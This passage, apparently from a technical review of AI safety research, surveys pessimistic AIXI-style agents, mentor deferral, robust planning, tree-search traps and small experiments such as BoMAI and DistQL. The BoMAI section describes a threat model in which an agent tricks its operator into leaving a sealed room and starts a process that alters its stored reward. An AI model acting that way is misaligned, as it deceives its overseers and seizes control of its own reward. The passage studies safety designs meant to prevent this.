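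### Later approximations of AIXI

Most later work enlarged the model class. *Context Tree Switching* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) changes the weighting rule so that the average covers a strictly larger class with about the same amount of computation, and it compressed a standard set of test files better than CTW did. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) introduces the agent Φ-AIXI-CTW, whose trees can branch on logical statements about the history as well as on individual recent bits. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023) calls Φ-AIXI-CTW the best approximation so far, but notes that it selects its statements at the start and can't change them later. The 2023 paper introduces DynamicHedgeAIXI, an agent that can take in new knowledge while it runs, and tests it on controlling an epidemic.

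AIQI, the agent in Kim and Lee's *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), does not plan. It uses CTW to predict the total reward it will collect over the next few steps after each possible action, then picks the action with the highest prediction. Kim and Lee compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4×4 grid, with eight runs of each. For the same computing time, AIQI collected more reward on all three. MC-AIXI-CTW had a reduced budget, including 40 simulations per decision on the grid, where Veness and colleagues had used 500. Kim and Lee note that it can reach optimal performance with orders of magnitude more computing.

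AIQI is a less promising basis for a pessimistic agent. It has no world-models, so it can't plan for the worst plausible world. It also takes a random action at least 1% of the time for as long as it runs, so in a world with a fatal action, it would eventually take that action. Kim and Lee's proof of near-optimal performance relies on these random actions.

All these experiments are small by the standards of modern machine learning. *From AGI to ASI* says that algorithms that approximate AIXI are still impractical, and predicts that brute-force versions will need very rapidly growing computing power to make steady gains in intelligence.

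### Pessimism over context trees

A pessimistic agent needs each plausible model's prediction and weight. Context-tree weighting (CTW) is fast because it computes the mixture without separating the models, so the first step in building a pessimistic agent on CTW is to recover them from the mixture.

The k-BCT algorithm, which Kontoyiannis and colleagues present in *Bayesian Context Trees* (2020), does this for ordinary time series. Given the same data as CTW and a number k, it returns the k trees with the highest posterior probability. It works from the bottom of the tree up, keeping a list of the k best subtrees at each node. For binary data, a node with two full lists below it has at most k² + 1 candidates, made up of every pairing of a subtree from each side and the option of stopping there. The algorithm keeps the best k of these. A tree's posterior weight is its probability divided by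 CTW's total, and the agent can add trees to its plausible set until their combined weight exceeds β. Since actions only serve as extra context, the method should also work for agents.

Suppose the agent in the earlier two-tree example receives a reward of 1 if the next bit is 0. An ordinary Bayesian agent expects a reward of 11/14, or about 0.79. With β = 0.8, the plausible set contains only the tree with memory, so the worst-case expected reward is 5/6. With β = 0.9, the set also includes the memoryless tree, and the worst case falls to 1/2.

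MC-AIXI-CTW has a separate tree for each bit, so a complete world-model is a combination of trees, which in Pac-Man would number 24. Even if the best tree for each bit had 90% of the weight, the best combination would have only about 8%, and covering 95% of the weight would take a great many combinations.

The prior is also a problem, because the β that the safety theorem requires depends on the prior weight of the dangerous model. If a danger follows one exact pattern of ten bits, the smallest tree that can represent it has ten branching points and eleven leaves, which gives it a weight of 2^(−21), or about one in two million. If the danger instead depends on a warning bit ten places back, regardless of the nine bits since, the tree must branch on every combination of those nine bits, and its weight drops to 2^(−2047). β would then need more than 600 nines after the decimal point.

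Φ-AIXI-CTW's logical statements could help with this. If one of them were "the warning bit was 1", a single branching point would be enough and the weight would be 1/8. But a person or a selection method has to choose that statement, and a method that learns from past data has no evidence for choosing it if the danger has never occurred.

### Dangers hidden inside a tree

An agent that takes the worst case over trees still averages within each tree, because the KT estimator averages over all possible biases of a coin. Suppose an action has worked 100 times and never failed. Under the KT estimator, the chance of failure next time is 0.5/101, or about 0.5%, but there is still a 5% probability that the true failure rate is above 1.9%. If the reward is 1 for success and −100 for failure, the action is worth about +0.5 at the average rate and about −0.9 at a rate of 1.9%. An agent that is pessimistic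 only about which tree is right would take the action, while one that is also pessimistic about the failure rate might refuse.

The same averaging breaks the safety proof, which requires the true environment and its doctored copy to have positive prior weight. Veness and colleagues point out that the true environment isn't in CTW's model class even when its structure matches one of the trees. The true environment has fixed probabilities at its leaves, whereas CTW's models keep adjusting theirs. Any particular set of probabilities is a single point in a continuum, so its prior weight is zero. This has little effect on prediction, because the adjusted probabilities soon approach the true ones.

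The safety proof requires the doctored copy to predict zero reward after an event E that has never happened. But a leaf for a context that has never occurred gives each bit a probability of 1/2, so the expected reward there is in the middle of the range that the bits can express. Even the most pessimistic choice of tree therefore predicts a middling reward for causing E.

The lower bound on the right tree's posterior weight is also weaker here. In the previous section, the weight of the truth was unlikely ever to fall below a fixed fraction of its prior weight. A KT leaf can lose a factor of up to 2√n over n observations compared with a leaf that had the right probability from the start, so the bound keeps falling as data accumulate. With ten leaves that have each seen 10,000 bits, it is lower by a factor of about 10^23. This is the worst case, and the right tree normally gains weight over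 time, but the earlier argument no longer gives a β that is high enough for the agent's whole life.

One remedy is to replace each KT estimator with a list of fixed probabilities, including 0 and 1, and to treat each combination as a separate model. Veness and colleagues mention such a fine grid as a theoretical device. With 100 possible values at each of ten leaves, a single tree becomes 10^20 models. A tree of limited depth also has no permanent record that E has happened. It can keep predicting zero reward only if the recent zeros in the history distinguish this situation from normal life.

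Adding a doctored copy by hand would be simpler. Veness and colleagues note that a weighted average of two mixtures is also a valid mixture, so a builder could add a model that predicts the same as CTW until E happens, and zero reward from then on. As before, a high enough β (here, anything above CTW's share of the weight) keeps the copy in the plausible set until E happens. The agent would then avoid causing E even if CTW were wrong about everything else. But the builder has to write a program that recognises E, so this is little more than a hand-written ban.

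### One worst model or a new one at each step

Even after a builder has solved these problems and has a set of plausible models, the agent still has to find the policy with the best worst case across them. The field of robust Markov decision processes studies this kind of planning, where the probabilities of moving between states are uncertain. Researchers often imagine an opponent who sees the agent's policy and picks the worst model for it.

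How often the opponent may pick a model matters. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example that amounts to a hallway with two doors. One door leads to a room with a reward of 1 and the other to an empty room, and both rooms lead back to the hallway. The two models disagree about which door is which. If the opponent must choose one model for the whole future, the agent can guess the first time and then stick with the door that turns out to be right. It averages half a reward in the first round and gets a full reward in every later one. The best policy that ignores the past averages only half a reward in every round.

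Suppose the opponent can choose separately for every state-action pair, which researchers call sa-rectangularity. The opponent can then make both doors lead to the empty room, although neither model allows this, and the agent's worst-case value is 0. A milder version, s-rectangularity, lets the opponent choose separately for each state, but the same choice must apply to all actions in that state. The agent can then secure half the rewards by tossing a coin in the hallway. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that sa-rectangularity can make policies too conservative, which is why researchers have proposed milder versions.

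They accept some excess caution because it makes planning much easier. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains that if the set of models is rectangular and convex (it contains every blend of its members), an algorithm can find the best policy in polynomial time by working backwards from later states to earlier ones. Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for one given policy can be NP-hard, so no fast general method is known. Grand-Clément shows this by constructing a set of models for which finding the worst case would also determine whether a network has a route that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2024) adds that the best policy may have to depend on the whole history.

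The hardness result applies to infinite sets of models. With a short list of models, the agent can evaluate a policy in each one and take the lowest value, but finding the best policy is still difficult. Suppose a late decision is between an option worth 1 in model A and 0 in model B, and another worth 0 in A and 1 in B. The better option is the one worth 1 in the model where the rest of the plan does worse. A planner that works backwards reaches this decision before it has worked out the rest of the plan, so it has to keep both options, and the number of combinations can multiply with every earlier decision.

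Cohen and Hutter's algorithm for the 2020 agent avoids this by choosing a new worst model at each step, and the safety guarantee still holds. The recalculated worst-case value is never higher than the value in any single plausible model, so a plan for which it is positive also has a positive value in the doctored copy, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. However, the agent may ask for help more often. In the hallway, it would call the mentor straight away. One call would be enough there, because the mentor's first choice would show which model is right, but when the evidence can't distinguish the models, the calls could go on indefinitely.

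### Traps that tree search misses

Sampling can cause the opposite error, making a plan look safer than it is. This isn't a serious problem for immediate disasters as long as the planner runs its simulations in the doctored copy, where every simulation of an action that causes E returns zero. But the planner would need separate simulations for each plausible model. At the speed Veness and colleagues reported for Tiger, a hundred models would take about 18 minutes per decision.

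When the planner draws its simulations from an average over models, it can easily miss rare dangers. If an action leads to disaster once in 1,000 times, there is a 61% chance that 500 simulations of that action will include no disaster. The planner also simulates only as far as its horizon, which was four steps in Pac-Man, so an action that leads unavoidably to disaster five steps later can look good.

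Even within the horizon, tree search can take extremely long to find one important outcome. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) shows this for UCT with a chain of decisions, at each of which the planner can stop and collect a reward or continue. With 25 decisions, stopping pays 0.96 at the first, 0.92 at the second and so on down to 0 at the last, but continuing all the way pays 1. Because the reward for stopping falls at each step, the planner spends nearly all its simulations on stopping early.

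Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, correct an oversight in the original proof. They show that with 25 decisions, a variant of UCT with stronger exploration needs at least 2^1024 simulations to find the reward at the end. Checking the full tree takes only 2^25 steps, about 34 million. Standard UCT does even worse, and a similar bound holds for the kind of search used in AlphaGo if its prior gives the two actions equal probability.

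In these examples the search misses a reward, but it could miss a trap in the same way. A pessimistic planner also has to search for the opponent's most damaging choices, and Coquelin and Munos note that their results extend directly to searches with an opponent. Reversing the rewards gives a chain in which the agent's prospects keep improving until the last step, which is a disaster. The search finds a large disaster no sooner than a small one, because neither can affect the averages until a simulation reaches it. Until then, the planner overestimates the worst-case value and may act when it should have called the mentor.

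Real problems are rarely this misleading. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) points out that such worst-case results don't explain why UCT plays Go so well with limited simulations. But success in Go is weak evidence about how UCT handles rare traps, because a Go program can lose thousands of practice games and learn from them.

Coquelin and Munos also propose a safer version of UCT that explores much more at the early decisions. With high probability, its scores are true upper bounds on the value of each action, so it avoids the worst failures. But it tries both actions almost equally often for a time that grows exponentially with the depth of the tree, even when one is obviously better.

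Cohen and Hutter's exhaustive planner isn't a realistic alternative either, because CTW gives some probability to every possible string of bits. In Tiger, the planner would have to consider more than 8 × 10^15 futures to look only five steps ahead.

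## Gridworld and memory experiments with small explicit model classes

Context trees can represent many worlds, but they can't exactly represent the true world or altered copies of it. In a small enough world, an agent can avoid this problem by keeping a list of all the worlds it might be in. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested AIXI and several of its relatives this way on square grids of tiles. Apart from the tests of MC-AIXI-CTW, these were the first substantial experiments on AIXI, and the first of any kind on its relatives. The software, AIXIjs, runs in a web browser and comes from Aslanides's master's thesis, *AIXIjs* (2016).

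### AIXI and its relatives in a gridworld

Each tile is empty, a wall or a dispenser. The agent starts in the top left corner and can move in four directions or stay put. It sees only which of the neighbouring tiles are walls. The reward is −1 for walking over an empty tile, −10 for bumping into a wall, and 100 with a fixed probability, usually 75%, for standing on a dispenser. A dispenser looks exactly like an empty tile, so the agent has to stand on it to tell the difference. The best long-term plan is to find the dispenser and stay there, which earns an average reward of 75 per step.

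Even this world has too many variants to list. With just two types of tile, a 6×6 grid has 2^36 possible layouts, or about 70 billion. Aslanides and colleagues therefore used two model classes that were more manageable.

In the location class, the agent knows the maze and the payout probability, but not where the dispenser is. A 10×10 grid then gives 100 models, each with a prior weight of 1%. If the agent steps on a tile and gets nothing, the weight of that tile's model drops to about 0.25%, because a dispenser there would have given nothing a quarter of the time. If the agent gets a reward of 100, the weights of all the other models drop to zero.

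In the Dirichlet class, named after the probability distribution it uses, the agent is also unsure about the walls, the number of dispensers, and their payouts. It keeps a separate belief about each tile and treats the tiles as independent. An update takes the same time whatever the size of the grid, but the agent no longer has a weighted list of complete worlds.

The main agent was AIXI with one of these classes in place of the universal mixture. Aslanides and colleagues compared it with three kinds of relative:

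- Thompson sampling draws one model at random from the posterior, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again.
- The MDL (minimum description length) agent acts on the simplest model that still fits the evidence.
- Knowledge-seeking agents ignore reward and look for improbable observations or for information.

All of them planned by tree search, usually with 600 simulations per decision and a horizon of six steps. The scores are averages over 50 runs.

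AIXI collected more reward with the Dirichlet class than with the location class, although the location class contains more correct information about the maze. Aslanides and colleagues explain that an agent with more to learn has more reason to explore, so it is less likely to get stuck. With both classes, AIXI practically stopped exploring after about 150 steps. In one 20×20 maze, it settled for a poor dispenser and never found a better one.

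Thompson sampling earned less reward than AIXI here, and its results varied a lot between runs, although it has a long-run optimality guarantee that AIXI lacks. When it drew a model with the dispenser more than six steps away, the dispenser was beyond the planning horizon, so the planner had no useful action to choose. The gap narrowed when both agents got 100 milliseconds per decision and a horizon of ten steps, because planning with one model takes less computation than planning with the whole mixture.

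Two other results depended heavily on implementation details. With a dispenser that always gave reward, the MDL agent clearly beat AIXI. All the models were equally simple, so Aslanides and colleagues had ranked them row by row from the top left, which made the agent search near its starting point first. AIXI did worse with this dispenser than with the unreliable one, although a reliable dispenser is easier to identify. It ruled out models so quickly that its short-horizon planner had trouble finding anything to aim for, which shows that an exact posterior is not enough for good decisions.

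These experiments had no mentors or traps, and the agents were not pessimistic. The worst that could happen to an agent was bumping into a wall or wasting time.

The location class would suit a pessimistic agent, though. A builder who worries that stepping on some tile could cause a disaster could copy every model once per tile and make stepping on that tile disastrous in the copy, which adds about 10,000 models. If all the models have equal weight and the acceptable failure probability is 5%, β must exceed roughly 0.999995. With at least 95% probability, the agent would then never be the first to step on any tile, so the mentor would have to explore the maze.

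This is harder with the Dirichlet class because it spreads its weight over very many combinations, as separate context trees for each bit do.

### Exploring for information

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduces Inq, short for "inquisitive", an agent designed to fix AIXI's tendency to settle on a policy too early. Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal, meaning that in every computable environment, the value of its policy approaches the best value available from its current position, with probability 1. The proof requires that the agent doesn't become ever more far-sighted. Thompson sampling and the agent BayesExp had only achieved a weaker version, in which the average shortfall over the agent's lifetime goes to zero. BayesExp acts purely to gain information for a while whenever it expects to learn enough.

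Inq measures what it learns by how much its posterior changes. If a model's weight goes from w to w′, the information gain is

Σ w′ × log(w′ / w),

summed over all the models. In the location class with 100 equally weighted models, finding the dispenser yields log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Stepping on one tile and getting nothing yields only about 0.006 bits.

At every step, Inq considers "expeditions" of every length m. Each is the plan that promised the most information over m steps from its starting point, which can be the current step or any of the m − 1 steps before it. Inq takes the next action of each expedition with probability

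min{1 / (m²(m + 1)), η × expected information gain},

where η is a constant. Otherwise it maximises expected reward. The cap keeps the total probability from exceeding 1. There are m possible starting points for each length, so expeditions of length m get at most 1/(m(m + 1)) between them, and these fractions sum to 1.

Inq decides at each step whether to continue, so it rarely finishes a long expedition. The chance of drawing a given six-step expedition is capped at 1/252 per step, so the chance of drawing it six times in a row is at most about 1 in 256 trillion. This is enough for a theorem about infinite time. Exploration eventually dies out because the prior has finite entropy, which leaves only a finite amount of information to gain.

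To run Inq, Cohen and colleagues used AIXIjs with a small class of gridworlds and limited expeditions to six steps. They found each expedition by tree search, with information gain in place of reward, then ran another search with the real reward, which can take 22 searches per step in total. With η = 1 and results averaged over 50 runs, Inq did about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling on 10×10 grids. On 20×20 grids it again matched BayesExp but beat Thompson sampling, which probably suffered more from sampling dispenser locations beyond its horizon.

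The gridworld is a fairly easy test of exploration because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, exploring it well just means visiting new tiles. They didn't compare Inq with AIXI, and the experiment again had no trap, mentor or pessimism. The optimality theorem doesn't cover the agent they ran, because it used a six-step horizon and a sampling planner. Some loss of optimality is unavoidable, since *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) proves that no computable agent can be asymptotically optimal in all computable environments.

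### Why thorough exploration meets traps

Strong asymptotic optimality, like the pessimistic agent's performance guarantee, does not count traps the agent has already fallen into. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020), by the designers of Inq, proves that an agent with this property can hardly avoid such traps.

Suppose the agent has tried some course of action five times and never tries it again, although it keeps getting the chance. A second world could be identical to the real one until the sixth attempt, and then give the maximum reward forever. This second world is computable, so an agent that is optimal in every computable world has to do well there too. But the agent can't tell the two worlds apart until the sixth attempt, so it would also stop after five attempts in the second world and miss that reward. It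 must therefore make a sixth attempt, and the same argument applies to every later one.

If each attempt has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 1%, its chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is at most about 0.004%. So with probability 1, the agent is eventually destroyed or loses the ability to reach its own destruction. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent that can't find a way to destroy itself has probably lost many other abilities. A similar theorem covers weakly optimal agents, for opportunities that recur with at least some minimum frequency.

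The proofs assume that the real world contains no such paradise. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq reach the same result without this assumption because of how they explore.

The imaginary paradise and the doctored copy in the pessimistic agent's safety proof both match the true environment until something unprecedented happens, so no evidence can rule out either beforehand. After that event, the paradise gives high reward and the doctored copy gives none. An asymptotically optimal agent has to keep checking for the paradise, whereas a sufficiently pessimistic agent acts as if the unprecedented event would end all reward.

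The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI, which isn't asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and an infinite list of models. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, with a 50% prior probability that it gives 0 forever. Trying the risky action once at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875, so the agent should explore then. If it tries the risky action at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that the action will never give a reward rises to 102/103. The expected value of another attempt is then at most about 0.46, which is less than the 0.5 from the safe action, so a Bayesian agent stops exploring.

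The theorem doesn't necessarily apply to a small model class either. An agent with the 100 gridworlds of the location class can stop exploring once it has found the dispenser, since no model in the class predicts a higher reward elsewhere. But if the maze contains traps, the agent may step on one while it is still searching.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

The 2020 paper also introduces an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. It defers to a mentor with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn about the world and the mentor by letting the mentor act for a while. The rest of the time, it maximises expected reward under its posterior. Like the pessimistic agent, it eventually matches or beats its mentor while deferring less and less, provided its model classes contain the truth. Cohen and colleagues emphasise that only the exploration is safe (provided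 the mentor is), because Mentee could still destroy itself by acting on a mistaken belief.

They tested it on 10×10 grids in AIXIjs, this time with traps:

- Each tile had a 20% chance of being a trap, which gave a reward of −30 on every later step, forever. Dispensers were equally common, but at least five moves from the start, and paid 1 with probability 75%.
- The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random.
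- The agents began with equal probabilities for each tile being empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap.
- Mentee also had a belief about which moves the mentor might make on each tile. There are 15 possible sets of moves per tile and so 15^100 possible mentors, but Mentee could update its belief about each tile separately.
- Tree search used 1,200 simulations per decision and a horizon of six steps, and the scores were averages over 20 runs.

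Mentee earned more reward than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and its own mentor. The other three learning agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps (± 2.5 percentage points), and its probability of deferring fell only slowly.

This experiment had a mentor and traps, but no pessimism, and I doubt that pessimism would have made much difference. An unvisited tile has at least a 25% chance of being a trap. Even if the agent could earn 1 per step otherwise, stepping on the tile would be worth at most 0.25 × (−30) + 0.75 × 1 = −6.75 per step, so any agent that maximises expected reward would refuse. Without a mentor, it would probably stay where it was and never find a dispenser, though Cohen and colleagues didn't include an agent without a mentor in the comparison.

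The traps were also a kind of danger the agents knew about in advance. A harder test would use a danger with a very small prior weight, which could have little effect on an ordinary average but would still affect an agent with a high β.

Mentee also doesn't infer danger from the mentor's behavior, because it keeps its beliefs about the mentor separate from its beliefs about the world. If the mentor keeps walking around a tile, Mentee learns that the mentor avoids the tile, but not that the tile may be dangerous.

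### The boxed agent and its memory penalty

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, use a similar mentor to address a different worry, that a capable agent would seize control of its own reward. Their design, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who gives the rewards. It maximizes reward only in the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode, with a reward of 0 for any remaining steps, so the agent should have nothing to gain from influencing the outside world.

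A separate human mentor takes over for entire episodes. The probability p of this is η times the expected information gain, or 1 if that is smaller. Because the prior contains only finite information, the total exploration has a limit:

expected sum of p² ≤ η × (entropy of the prior) / (w(μ) × w(mentor)).

Here w(μ) and w(mentor) are the prior weights of the true environment and the true mentor policy. With ten equally likely environments, ten equally likely mentor policies and η = 1, the bound is about 460. The expected number of episodes in which the mentor has more than a 10% chance of taking over is then at most 46,000. For the imitating agent discussed earlier, also with ten mentor-models, the corresponding bound was around 4 trillion steps. An episode can contain many steps, but the bounds differ mainly because the imitator has to query whenever its plausible mentor-models disagree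 about an action, while BoMAI defers to the mentor only in order to learn.

When BoMAI acts by itself, it isn't pessimistic, since it plans with the single most probable world-model. If nobody has ever tampered with the computer's memory, a model in which the reward is whatever the operator enters fits the evidence perfectly, and so does a model in which the reward is whatever number ends up in memory. An agent that plans with the second model might trick the operator into leaving the room and starting some process that changes the stored number.

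Cohen and colleagues try to settle this with the prior. Their world-models are programs that can use unlimited memory between episodes but only ℓ cells during an episode. A model's prior weight is proportional to b^ℓ, where b is between 0 and 1. (They call it β, but it is unrelated to the pessimism parameter.) A model in which outside events can affect the current reward has to keep track of the outside world during the episode, while a model in which they can't affect it can leave this until afterwards. If keeping track takes 20 extra cells and b is 0.1, the first model's prior weight is reduced by a factor of 10^20.

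The safety theorem assumes that any sufficiently accurate model with the dangerous incentive needs more memory than the true model. Under this assumption, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1 as b approaches 0. However, a small b also penalises the true model. If modelling the room takes 1,000 cells, b = 0.1 gives the true model a prior weight of roughly 10^(−1000) at best, and the bound on the mentor's work becomes useless.

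BoMAI is far too demanding to run, but Cohen and colleagues roughly tested the idea behind the memory assumption, that modelling a larger system takes more memory. They used the September 2019 OpenAI Gym Leaderboard, a public list of learning agents and their scores on standard control problems. For each problem, they picked the agent with the smallest neural network among those that scored above the median. They measured memory by the width of the network's widest hidden layer, and the size of the problem by how many numbers describe its state. They left out problems in which the agent sees raw pixels.

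In the ten resulting data points, networks were generally wider for problems with more state variables. The network for balancing a pendulum, which has 3 state variables, had a width of 8. Landing a simulated spacecraft has 8 variables and used a width of 64, and controlling a two-legged walking robot has 24 and used 400. Widths also differed between problems with the same number of variables. A harder course for the same robot used 1,600, four times the width, and a second version of the landing problem used 128, twice the width. This may be because some problems are more difficult or because programmers rarely look for the smallest network that works.

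The check also had no sealed room, mentor, trap or tampering. Its networks came from agents trained to score well, and such agents don't necessarily model their environment. Cohen and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. Their longer paper, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), still relies on a formal assumption that they probe with data but don't prove. A closer test would compare a system with a larger one that contains it, as the outside world contains the room, but in 2019 they found no existing data of this kind.

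## A pessimistic Q-learning agent that asks for help

Mentee and BoMAI both had a mentor, but neither was pessimistic. In 2021, Jamie Bernardi, David Reber, Magdalena Wache, Peter Barnett and Max Clarke built a pessimistic agent with a mentor, basing it on Cohen and Hutter's design. They built it at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which new collaborators spend a few months on a research project. Michael Cohen advised them, and they released their code.

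The team stopped using world-models because the original agent is intractable in all but very simple environments. Their Distributional Q-Learning (DistQL) agent directly estimates how much reward each action will lead to. It keeps a distribution over each estimate and acts on the low end of that distribution.

### Learning values without a model

Q-learning is a standard way to learn how good each action is without learning how the world works. In its simplest form, the agent keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for every state s and action a. This number estimates the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. When the agent takes the action, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it computes a target and moves its estimate part of the way towards it:

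target = (1 − γ) × r + γ × (the highest Q in state s′)

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × target.

Here α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.8, the reward is 0.9 and the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 0.4. The target is then 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5. With α = 0.1, an old estimate of 0.3 rises to 0.32.

This takes very little computation. A 10×10 grid with five actions needs a table of 500 numbers, and each step changes just one of them. The agent doesn't have to update a posterior over worlds or search a tree of futures, because the estimate for the next state already accounts for everything after it. But the table is only useful if the agent keeps returning to the same states and if the state contains everything that matters for the future, two assumptions that Cohen and Hutter had deliberately avoided.

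Pessimistic versions of Q-learning are much older than this project. Cohen and Hutter mention a 1994 method by Heger that maximises the return in the worst possible case, and experiments by Gaskett in 2003 in which such extreme pessimism did more harm than good. The problem is easy to see in a grid surrounded by cliffs, with a slippery floor that occasionally moves the agent one tile in a random direction. From any tile, some run of bad luck ends at the bottom of a cliff, so every action on every tile has a worst case of 0, however much experience the agent gains.

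Gaskett's alternative values an action as if, at each later step, the agent might pick the worst action with some fixed probability. If the best next action is worth 0.8, the worst is worth 0 and the probability is 10%, the next state's value is 0.72. This makes the agent keep its distance from cliffs it knows about. However, its caution does not decrease with experience, whereas Cohen and Hutter's agent becomes less cautious as it rules out models.

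### A low quantile in place of the worst world

DistQL bases its caution on what the agent doesn't know. The agent picks actions using an approximate i-quantile of the Q-value, Qᵢ, with i below 0.5. The i-quantile of a distribution is the number with a share i of the distribution at or below it, so the 0.5-quantile is the median. The distribution over Q-values replaces the posterior over world-models, and the quantile replaces the worst case over the plausible set. A lower i makes the agent more pessimistic, as a higher β did before.

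One of the simplest ways to represent such a distribution is with a beta distribution, which describes beliefs about a number between 0 and 1 with two counts, roughly one for successes and one for failures. In the following invented example, both counts start at 1, which makes every value equally likely, so the 5% quantile is 0.05. When a target arrives, the agent adds it to the first count and adds 1 minus the target to the second.

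The target in the example above is still 0.5, but the 0.4 for the next state is now also a low quantile. This target raises both counts to 1.5 and the 5% quantile from 0.05 to about 0.097. A second target of 0.5 raises the quantile to about 0.135. An untried action stays at 0.05, so the agent prefers the tried action even though the average estimate for both is 0.5.

The method's name makes it easy to confuse with distributional reinforcement learning, an established field in which "distribution" usually means something else. Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, model how much the reward itself varies from one attempt to the next. Suppose a machine pays 1 half the time and nothing otherwise. The 5% quantile of its payouts is 0, however often the agent plays. But the 5% quantile of the agent's belief about the average payout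 rises from about 0.27 after ten plays with five wins to about 0.47 after 1,000 plays with 500 wins. A pessimistic agent needs the second kind of quantile to become confident enough to stop asking for help. The distinction matters in the team's experiment because the rewards were random.

### When to ask

In the original rule, the agent defers to the mentor if X, the mentor's value under randomly drawn models, exceeds Y, the agent's worst-case value, by more than a random amount Z, or if Y is 0. An agent without world-models can't calculate X, but it can keep a second table that estimates the mentor's value in each state. Each time the mentor acts, the agent moves its estimate for that state towards (1 − γ) × r + γ × (the mentor's estimated value in the next state). For Y, it can use the highest Qᵢ in the current state.

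The test for Y = 0 needs more care, because Y never reaches exactly 0 in the beta example. In a state the agent has never seen, Y is 0.05. Suppose the agent reaches a new tile at the edge of a cliff and estimates the mentor's value at 0.4. If Z is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent has only a 17.5% chance of asking for help. Otherwise, it chooses at random among four directions, which all have a Qᵢ of 0.05. Overall, it steps off the cliff about one time in five.

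A threshold solves this. If the agent always asks when Y is below 0.1, it asks on every visit to the new tile until some action has a Qᵢ above 0.1. With targets of 0.5, this takes two demonstrations of the same action. The agent can then act for itself, and it chooses the demonstrated action over the unknown ones. So most of the safety on new tiles comes from a threshold the builder picks, and the original theory gives no guidance on choosing it.

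Using a single estimate for X can also make the agent stop asking too early. Suppose the mentor has some early bad luck, so the agent estimates the mentor's value at 0.2 when it is really 0.8, and the agent's own Y is 0.3. X then never exceeds Y, so the agent stops asking, and the estimate never improves because the agent updates it only when the mentor acts. The original agent draws X at random from its posterior, so it keeps some chance of asking for as long as it remains credible that the mentor is better. Cohen and Hutter's proof that the agent matches its mentor relies on this. A Q-learning agent could do the same by drawing X from a distribution over the mentor's value.

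### The gridworld with cliffs

The team tested DistQL in a finite gridworld with random rewards and transitions. Cliffs surrounded the grid, and stepping over the edge meant a reward of 0 forever. The mentor moved at random but safely. According to the team, the agent eventually stopped asking for help, collected more reward than the mentor and never fell off a cliff.

The result is encouraging, since even the 2020 theorems guarantee only that the agent will do at least as well as its mentor in the long run, not that it will beat the mentor. It shows that a pessimistic agent with a mentor can learn something useful with a practical amount of computation. But the test was easy in a way that makes it hard to attribute the result to pessimism.

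Cohen and Hutter describe a simpler method, without quantiles, that may be enough for a weak agent in a simple environment. The agent assumes that the world has finitely many states and only takes actions it has seen the mentor take in the same state. On the team's grid, such an agent would never choose to step off a cliff, because the mentor never does. If it also learned ordinary Q-values for the actions it had seen, it would soon do better than a mentor who picks among them at random. It would also stop needing help once it had seen enough.

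A low quantile can improve on this simple method when the mentor's record is mixed. Suppose the mentor has taken a shortcut once, for a high reward, and a longer path 50 times, with reliably decent results. The simple method would switch to the shortcut after that one success, while a pessimistic agent would wait for more evidence. A grid in which some shortcuts fail one time in ten would show this difference. Running the same agent there with i at 0.5 would show how much the low quantile affects the agent's behavior.

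A mentor who moves at random is also a surprisingly good teacher, because over time it demonstrates every safe action on every tile, which lets the agent compare them and pick the best. A more competent mentor who always took the same path would demonstrate only one action per tile. In the invented version with a threshold, the agent would follow that path forever, since every other action would keep its initial value of 0.05. This is consistent with the 2020 performance guarantee, but it suggests the agent may find it harder to surpass a good mentor than a bad one.

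The absence of falls is also weaker evidence of safety than a theorem. If an agent takes 10,000 independent steps without falling, we can be 95% confident that its chance of falling is below about 3 in 10,000 per step. At a rate just under that limit, it would still probably fall within the next 10,000 steps. Cohen and Hutter's bound holds however long the agent runs.

Finally, falling off a cliff reduced the reward to 0, which gave the agent a reason to avoid it. The original agent is also supposed to avoid disasters that don't affect its reward, such as flooding the flat downstairs. DistQL could avoid these too, because its table gives a low value to any action that nobody has tried, whether or not it would cause a flood. But if the mentor had once caused a flood and the reward had stayed high, DistQL would learn to repeat the action. The original agent's safety theorem has the same gap,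 since it only covers events that haven't happened yet.

### Quantiles of whole plans and quantiles of single actions

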